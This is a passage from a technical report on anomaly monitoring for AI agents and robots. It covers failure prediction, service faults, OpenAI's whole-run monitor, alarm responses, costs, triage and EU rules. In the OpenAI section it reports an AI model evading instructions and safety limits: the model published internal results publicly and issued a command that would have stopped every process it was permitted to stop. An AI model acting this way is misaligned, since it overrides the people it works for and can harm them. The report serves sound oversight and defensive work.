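| Which model ran | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Last eight steps of the run so far | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Whole run so far | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The predictors in the last two rows were not given the identity of the running model as input, but their scores follow the same pattern as those in the second row. Adding the whole-run predictor to the difficulty and model scores lowered the pooled AUROC by 0.001.

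The argument about how to measure is hard to dispute, but the claim that early prediction is nearly impossible rests on narrower evidence. The two studies share an author, rely mostly on coding tasks, and mostly use fairly simple predictors. Neither tested PrefixGuard or the monitor by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' monitor waits until step 20 and is trained partly on paired runs of the same task, with test progress as an extra training signal, so it may recognise more bad runs.

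A high pooled AUROC can still help a team choose which finished runs to review, since runs of hard tasks fail more often. But a high pooled AUROC is a poor reason to stop a run, because the same alarm could have come before the run began. In a simulation by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, stopping runs early was worthwhile only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

A team can measure this for its own agent by running the agent several times on each of some tasks. Only tasks with at least one success and one failure are useful. If the agent solves a task 90% of the time, four attempts have a 34% chance of including both outcomes, and ten have a 65% chance.

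### Faults in the service behind an agent

A fault in the service that runs an agent's model can also make the agent perform worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that affected its Claude models. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or syntax errors into code. The third was a compiler bug that could remove the most likely next word from consideration.

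Users began to complain in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Its tests did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The faults affected different platforms at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.

The routing fault shows how an average can hide a serious problem. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. After Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, that share reached 16% in the worst hour. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of requests normally fail and 40% of those sent to the wrong servers do. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall failure rate rises from 20% to 20.16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the 5% level, a standard test would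 need about a million labelled requests from before the fault and a million from after it began. With 16% affected, it would need about 2,600 from each period. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would take only about 80 requests from each.

Teams should therefore keep separate baselines for each server type, software version, platform and type of task. A breakdown by user could also have helped, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server during this period.

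Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests, which it planned to run continuously on the live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters, a simple rule suited to detecting the second fault.

In spring 2026 the company had a similar experience with Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes, which the table lists alongside the earlier faults.

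| Change or fault | Start | First fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Wrong characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted after a break | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
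| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

These times cover both discovery and repair. The longest is a special case because Anthropic had deliberately reduced the agent's reasoning to make it faster, and reversed the decision when users objected.

Claude Code was supposed to clear its old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug made it do so on every turn after that, which left it forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The instruction to write shorter messages had also passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

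In both years, user reports were the first sign of trouble. Users can also keep their own baselines. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and reported a shift in the agent's behaviour (InfoQ, 2026). A company that depends on someone else's model can keep the same kind of record and compare the number of repeats and retries before and after each update.

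### Monitoring whole runs at OpenAI

The long-running model whose internal use OpenAI paused in 2026 could take actions that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reads the whole run so far and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue.

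OpenAI tested the monitor and the other new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It didn't publish a detection rate. The model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay. Because every case came from a known incident, the test also can't measure how often the monitor interrupts harmless work. OpenAI describes the first version of the monitor as deliberately conservative and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

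The severity ratings also call for some caution. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no harm only because it happened to time out before it ran.

Operators may need to discover unwanted actions much faster than a fall in quality. In one incident, OpenAI's model published its results on a public website despite instructions to share them only internally. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, mention an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. That is a long time for data to be exposed, although finding the faults in the table above within two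 hours would be an excellent result.

### The costs of logging and review

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that few companies have the infrastructure to monitor agents at scale. They give the example of a bank that uses agents to check new customers' identities and credit histories. Storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be too expensive, and the records are spread across several companies that don't share them.

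Automated checks add computing costs. Anthropic's classifiers that detect policy violations originally increased the cost of running its models by 23%, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more expensive one on the small share that looked risky. Google's two layers use the same principle.

People then have to review the alarms. In the two-layer example above, 160 alarms a day at 10 minutes each take about 27 hours, or more than three people's working days. Without the first layer, the 5,085 alarms would take about 850 hours. Reviewers also need to know the subject. At the bank, they have to decide whether an agent's judgement about a customer was defensible or discriminatory. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important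 ones.

One suggestion is to monitor high-stakes agents more closely than, say, one that summarises meetings. Network engineers save money by logging only a sample of the traffic, such as one packet in 1,000, but such a sample, like test transcripts chosen at random, seldom includes a rare problem. A cheaper way to cover every session is to record only the tool names, counts and data volumes, and to keep the full text for a short time in case an alarm requires it.

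This would also help with privacy, because an agent's logs can contain medical questions, passwords or confidential code. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection works only if the customer records the contents of prompts and responses. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a separate, more private service that looks for malicious code and similar threats. It analyses the data in memory and stores them only if it finds an incident, so nobody can later search the discarded data for newly discovered problems.

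Even tool calls can reveal personal information, since a search for a patient's record contains the patient's name. Srikumar and Nguyen want developers to decide at the start what to log, who can read it and how long to keep it. Strict limits can also make bugs harder to find. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when engineers can read users' conversations, and in 2025 the rules kept engineers from examining faulty answers they needed to find the bugs, unless users had submitted those answers as feedback.

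## Acting on alarms and keeping the monitor current

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the system or a person has to respond. Developers usually choose the response in advance, and their choice determines how much disruption a false alarm causes. The table lists five common responses, starting with the mildest.

| Response | Lane-keeping car | Coding agent | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
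| Log | Save the last minute of video | Save the full trace | Storage and a reviewer's time |
| Ask a person | Tell the driver to take over | Ask the user to approve the next command | An interruption, and less attention to later alarms |
| Slow down | Reduce speed and leave a bigger gap | Run one command at a time and check each result | A longer trip or run |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Use a perception system without neural networks | Follow a fixed script with read-only tools | Worse performance until the system switches back |
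| Stop | Pull over or brake to a halt | End the run | A possible rear-end collision, or lost work |

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on what share of the alarms are real. If 10 of 100 are real, the average benefit of responding to a real alarm must be more than nine times the average harm of responding to a false one. Saving a minute of video probably meets this condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway may not. Developers can set several thresholds, so that a slightly unusual score only starts a recording and a very unusual one slows or stops the car.

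### Trying each response from the same moment

To measure the benefit of a response, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Nobody can repeat the same moment on a real road, but a simulator can restore it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, used this method to study robot arms that handle objects:

1. They ran 1,562 simulated attempts at tasks, of which 262 failed, and saved the complete state of the simulator and the robot's policy every 8 or 10 steps.
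2. They restored a saved state and let the policy continue, with small random changes to the arm's movements.
3. They restored the same state again and ran a fixed recovery script before returning control to the policy. The script freezes the arm, lowers it and opens the gripper in some cases, and then draws the arm back.
4. They repeated each response at least four times from each state they tested, and up to 16 times where the result was close. This produced 128,340 simulated continuations.

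A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. The robot had only the time left in the original attempt, which ended at step 220.

One of the two main test sets had 481 attempts by a policy called OpenVLA-OFT, and 66 failed. Only 14 of these failures contained a saved state from which the policy could recover by continuing. When it could either continue or run a fixed recovery script, the number rose to 34. The other 32 failures were not recoverable from any saved state with either response, so a perfectly timed alarm would probably not have prevented them. A better recovery method might prevent some of them, since the study tried only one script.

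Many alarms also came too late. The last recoverable state was typically at step 44 if the policy continued and at step 64 with the script. A simple monitor that detects when the arm stops making progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average. The chance to recover often ended early, so a late alarm doesn't prove that a monitor is badly designed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate that alarms at random times would also have been too late for about 73% of the recoverable failures.

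The script did not always help. When the researchers weakened the policy by adding more noise to its movements, 51 of 87 failures had a recoverable state if the policy continued, but only 41 did with the script. Developers therefore need to test a response with the policy it is meant to rescue.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

The study also examined a more drastic response, which is to stop the attempt, reset the scene and start again. The researchers calculated the cost of this response from the recorded attempts. Stopping early saves time if the attempt was going to fail, but wastes a reset if it was going to succeed. The two effects balance when the false-alarm rate is

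f* = [p/(1 − p)] × [d c (T_f − t_d)] / [1 + c (t_fa − T_s) + C]

The table explains the terms and gives their values for the progress monitor with OpenVLA-OFT. All costs are in units of one reset.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of attempts that fail | 0.1372 |
| d | Share of failures that raise an alarm | 0.879 |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.00103 |
| T_f | Length of a failed attempt | 220 steps |
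| t_d | Average time of a true alarm | Step 133 |
| t_fa | Average time of a false alarm | Step 61.9 |
| T_s | Average length the falsely stopped attempts would have had | 116 steps |
| C | Expected cost of completing a task with no monitor | 0.2972 |

The value of c is an assumption. The researchers chose it so that a typical successful attempt, which takes 97 steps, counts a tenth as much as a reset.

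Out of 1,000 attempts, about 137 fail, and the monitor raises an alarm on about 121 of them. Each alarm saves 220 − 133 = 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, so together they save about 10.8 resets. A false alarm adds one reset and a replacement attempt equivalent to 0.30 resets, but saves the 54 steps left in the stopped attempt, equivalent to 0.06 resets. The net loss is about 1.24 resets per false alarm, so the savings offset 8.7 false alarms. Since 863 attempts would have succeeded, the break-even false-alarm rate is 8.7/863, or about 1.0%.

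The researchers had set the monitor's threshold to produce false alarms on 5% of successful attempts, but the rate on the test data was 7.25%. At that rate, 1,000 attempts include about 63 false alarms, which add 78 resets and prevent only 11. According to Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, the monitor raised the number of resets per completed task by 0.0835, or 28%, compared with having no monitor.

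An ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step would save all 220 steps, but its break-even rate would still be only 2.8% to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% for the other policy, π0.5. The exact figure depends on when false alarms occur and how long the interrupted attempts would have lasted.

None of the four types of monitor in the study reliably reduced costs on the two main test sets. A rule that stopped every unfinished attempt at step 168 added only about 0.004 resets per completed task for OpenVLA-OFT, much less than the progress monitor added. Responding with the recovery script instead of a reset cut the monitors' extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still did not clearly reduce overall cost. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test data.

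Across 15 combinations of these monitors and test sets, five of the usual measures of detection and timing gave favourable results in 61 of 75 cases, but none of the 15 combinations was clearly cheaper than having no monitor. The cases overlap, so they are not 75 independent results. Some detection scores were also misleadingly high because every failed attempt lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly.

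The break-even rates are small largely because all 262 failures in the study were time-outs. The robot ran out of time and needed a reset anyway, so stopping early saved only time. Real robots can also break things, so stopping one early could prevent damage as well.

The monitor's break-even rate rises from 1.0% to about 11% if each failure also causes damage equivalent to one reset and every detected failure triggers an alarm early enough to prevent that damage. The monitor's actual rate of 7.25% is then acceptable. If the damage is equivalent to ten resets, the break-even rate is about 50%. An alarm that comes after the damage provides none of this extra benefit.

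Alarms can also be worthwhile when failures are common. With the weakened policies, a monitor modelled on the SAFE detector reduced the number of resets per completed task in three of six tests. The largest reduction was 0.043, on a test set in which 34% of attempts failed.

### Interrupting language-model agents

An agent's run is easier to restart than a robot's, but an interruption can still do more harm than good. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, called a critic, to predict during a run whether the agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks outside its training data. When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. Each run allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions.

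The table gives success rates on two benchmarks. HotPotQA consists of questions that require facts from several documents, and ALFWorld consists of simulated household tasks.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | No critic | Undo last action | Add a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
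| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

The critic helped slightly on ALFWorld, where most runs fail, and usually did harm on HotPotQA. On GAIA, a third benchmark of 30 general assistant tasks, it lowered the success rate of all three models. If p is the share of runs that fail without the critic, r the share of those that it rescues, and s the share of successful runs that it spoils, then

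change in success rate = p r − (1 − p) s

The critic therefore helps only if the failure rate p is greater than s/(r + s), where r is the share of failures it rescues and s is the share of successes it spoils. In a trial with 50 ALFWorld tasks, 89% of runs failed, and the critic rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes. The failure rate was above the threshold of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so Vasudev and colleagues predicted a gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised the success rate for Qwen-3-8B by a statistically significant 2.8 percentage points.

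They recommend a trial of 50 to 100 tasks before any team turns on such interventions. A trial this small gives only rough estimates when one outcome is rare. The ALFWorld figures would fit three runs of each task with 16 successes, nine of which the critic spoiled. With nine of 16 spoiled, the true value of s could be between about 30% and 80%.

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated the benefit of a perfect predictor, which would let the system undo actions only in runs that were going to fail. On HotPotQA, the success rate would rise by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Undoing an action would turn only 11% to 18% of the failing runs into successes. This limit comes from the response, so a better response might raise it. But more detailed feedback did not reliably help. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's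 own model raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without the critic, and lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Running the agent twice and choosing the better result has more potential. If the choice were always correct, the gains would be 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points. This takes about twice the compute and still needs a reliable way to choose. It is also unsuitable for actions that affect the outside world, since an agent can't send two versions of an email and then choose one.

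Most of the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that were already going well. After the system undid a correct answer, the agent often switched to an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions until the run reached its limit of three. The agent often failed to recover after that, even with many actions left. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend waiting at least two steps before intervening. In one test, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 53% of the time when interventions were allowed only after step 5, compared with 57% without any. The test used 100 questions, so the difference could be due to chance.

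Waiting may also mean missing chances to recover. In the robot study, most of the useful chances came early, so a later alarm would have rescued fewer failing attempts, although it would also have spoiled fewer that were going to succeed. Developers have to measure both effects for their own system.

The critic may also be less accurate than its AUROC suggests. The test data came from only 21 tasks, so the critic could have scored well partly by recognising hard tasks, the problem with pooled AUROC described in the previous section. In live use on HotPotQA, intervening at random times, as often as the critic did, gave a 49% success rate, close to the critic's 51%. Because the live results may partly reflect an inaccurate critic, the estimate for perfect prediction is better evidence that predicting failure is not enough.

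Both studies measure completed tasks, but some agent failures do harm that a second attempt can't undo. Suppose a monitor asks the user to confirm any unusual deletion. Each question takes a minute, and a wrong deletion destroys eight hours of work. If the user always recognises a wrong deletion, asking saves time overall if more than one in 480 flagged deletions is wrong. Asking also leaves the agent's work intact, so a false alarm is less likely to spoil the run.

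### Finding the cause of an alarm

After the immediate response, engineers have to find out what caused the alarm. This process is called *triage*. Naveed and colleagues mention an earlier review that divides the handling of problems in live systems into five steps: define, measure, assess, act and control. Triage covers assessing the problem and deciding how to act. A practical procedure is as follows:

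1. Save the inputs, outputs, anomaly scores and software versions before anything overwrites them.
2. Reproduce the event by replaying the recording through the same versions of the model and monitor.
3. Classify the cause as a sensor fault, a new condition, a model error or a monitor error.
4. Fix the cause, and add the event to a set of *regression tests*, which the team runs after every change to make sure that old faults have not returned.

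**Reproducing the event.** If replaying the event gives a different anomaly score from the original, the recording may be incomplete. This is how Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that their program had not restored the sensor noise correctly in some tests, which they then had to rerun. Language-model agents are harder to check because they can behave differently on each run. If a fault occurs in 20% of runs, a single replay will probably miss it, but ten replays have an 89% chance of showing it at least once.

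**Classifying the cause.** Engineers should rule out a sensor fault first, since bad data can make a working model or monitor look faulty. The table lists the evidence for each cause and a suitable response.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Fix | Regression test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Two sensors disagree, or the problem disappears after a repair | Repair the sensor and add a rule that detects the fault | The faulty recording must raise an alarm |
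| New condition | The data are valid, but nothing in the training data resembles them | Extend the training data, or keep the system out of that condition | The system must handle the condition or refuse it |
| Model error | The input is valid and familiar, but the output is wrong | Correct the training data or the model | The model must give the right output |
| Monitor error | The system worked properly but the monitor raised an alarm, or it failed without one | Change the signal, reference data or threshold | The harmless case must pass and known failures must raise alarms |

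For an agent, a tool that returns corrupted data counts as a sensor fault. Naveed and colleagues also point to bugs in the *pipeline*, the software that prepares data, then trains and deploys models. These bugs can corrupt data in the same way, so a team should check for them at the same stage.

One event can reveal faults in both the model and the monitor. When the lane-keeping car mistakes a tar seam for a lane line without raising an alarm, the model is wrong and the monitor has missed the failure. The team may be able to fix the model by adding images of tar seams to its training data, but the monitor may need a different signal. The monitor for the glider off Mallorca raised a false alarm when the glider was working normally at an unfamiliar pitch setting, so the team needed to change only the monitor.

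If a fault appears only sometimes, a single successful run is weak evidence that a fix worked. If the fault occurs in 20% of runs, ten runs will all succeed about 11% of the time even if the fix did nothing. With fourteen runs, that chance falls to about 4%.

### Updating the monitor

A team should recalibrate the monitor after every model update, even if the model has improved. Suppose 99% of a coding agent's successful bug fixes take at most 80 steps, and the monitor raises an alarm on longer runs. A new version of the model works in smaller steps, so 6% of its successful fixes take more than 80. With 1,000 successful fixes a day, the number of false alarms rises from 10 to 60, although the agent is no less reliable. If a new version instead takes fewer steps, the old limit may be too high to catch the runs that go wrong.

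The team has to run the new version on a set of saved tasks, calculate the scores again and choose a new threshold, because the old traces record the behaviour of the old version. It should then check the false-alarm rate on separate tasks. In the robot study, the threshold for the monitor modelled on SAFE was meant to give a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the average rate on new tasks was 26.5%, even though the robot's policy hadn't changed.

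The monitor's reference data can become outdated even if the model stays the same, for example when a car enters a region with different road markings. The team could add recent data automatically, but the monitor might then learn to treat a fault as normal. Because the monitor has flagged the new data as unusual, the team needs other evidence that the system handled it correctly before adding it.

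Stocco and Tonella (2020), in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, tried two ways of identifying false alarms from SelfOracle, the autoencoder-based crash monitor. One used the driving network's uncertainty, measured with Monte Carlo dropout, and the other used the car's distance from the centre of the lane. Their program treated an alarm as false if the network was confident on that frame or the car was within 1.5 metres of the centre. They then added such frames to the training data and retrained the autoencoder.

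After retraining, the monitor's false-alarm rate fell from 5.12% to 0.09% in normal conditions and from 13.48% to 1.05% in light rain. These results came from a small experiment on one simulated track, with the car limited to 15 miles per hour. The test after retraining used the same track and conditions, so the results don't show how well the monitor would work on a new road.

The monitor detected both of the experiment's real failures before and after retraining, but with only two cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 22%. The test of the uncertainty measure is similarly limited. The measure correctly identified 94% of the false alarms in light rain as harmless, but a program that called every alarm harmless would have identified all of them.

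Stocco and Tonella acknowledge that a car may drive acceptably through a situation that the monitor should still flag. If the program adds that situation to the reference data, the monitor may miss a similar one that causes a crash. Checking both the network's uncertainty and the car's position would be safer than checking either alone. For example, a network that confidently follows a tar seam would pass the uncertainty check, but the car's position might reveal the error.

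Later research gives more reason for caution about the uncertainty measure. In the comparison by Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, a monitor based on Monte Carlo dropout failed to flag 17% of failures three seconds before they happened. A program that treated low-uncertainty frames as harmless could therefore add frames from just before these missed failures to the reference data. In their 2026 car-park tests, Aslam and colleagues also used an alarm to collect new training data, but only in a single staged scene.

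Teams can reduce the risk of learning faults as normal in several ways:

- They can wait before using new data, so that faults discovered later can be excluded.
- They can have a person review a random sample of the new data.
- They can keep an archive of past failures and injected faults, and reject any update that stops the monitor from detecting them.
- They can run the old and new monitors side by side for a while and examine the cases on which they disagree.

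The archive should also contain normal data from earlier periods. Stocco and Tonella warn that a monitor trained mostly on recent data may fit it too closely. For example, a monitor retrained only on summer drives may raise needless alarms in winter. The original reference data also help detect slow faults, such as a camera lens that gradually clouds, which a comparison with recent data can miss.

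### Legal duties and standards

*Article 72* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. A provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The European Commission publishes the current text of the article on its AI Act Service Desk.

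A provider could use anomaly detection to meet the duty in Article 72, but the article does not mention it, and the provider could instead analyse complaints or measure accuracy on labelled samples. Article 14, on human oversight, is more specific. The version adopted in 2024 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to monitor it for anomalies, but it does not prescribe an automatic detector.

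In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. The main dates are now as follows:

| Rule or document | Date |
|---|---|
| General application of the Act, including Article 72 | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission guidance and a template for monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |
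| High-risk requirements for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the postponement covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems. The postponement does not list Article 72, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* (2026) confirms that the general application date has not changed. Article 72 therefore appears to apply already, but it probably has little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

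Article 72 would not normally cover either of the main examples used here. Annex III does not list ordinary coding agents among its high-risk uses, but it does cover a bank's agent that assesses customers' creditworthiness, so that agent's provider should prepare for December 2027. Cars fall under separate EU vehicle legislation, and the Act exempts AI systems that are high-risk because of that legislation from most of its provisions, including this article. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to this group, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, so many industrial robots will follow machinery law instead.

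Article 72 still covers medical devices, and manufacturers may combine the new monitoring plan with the one they already need under medical-device law. Mirto and colleagues report that the EU's Medical Devices Regulation already imposes binding duties to monitor devices after sale and document the results. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued final guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, in which a manufacturer describes planned changes to an AI-enabled device, but its guidance on managing such devices throughout their lifetime is still a draft. Mirto and colleagues summarise the expectations as evidence over a device's lifetime, traceability and control of changes, none of which is tied to a particular detection method.

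For automated driving, UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, requires automated lane-keeping systems to recognise failures and situations they can't handle, ask the driver to take over, and bring the car to a safe stop if the driver does not respond. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, addresses hazards that arise when no component has broken, such as a camera system misreading a road marking, and includes monitoring after release. Both concern the hazards a developer must manage and let the developer choose the method, whether a statistical anomaly detector or something else.
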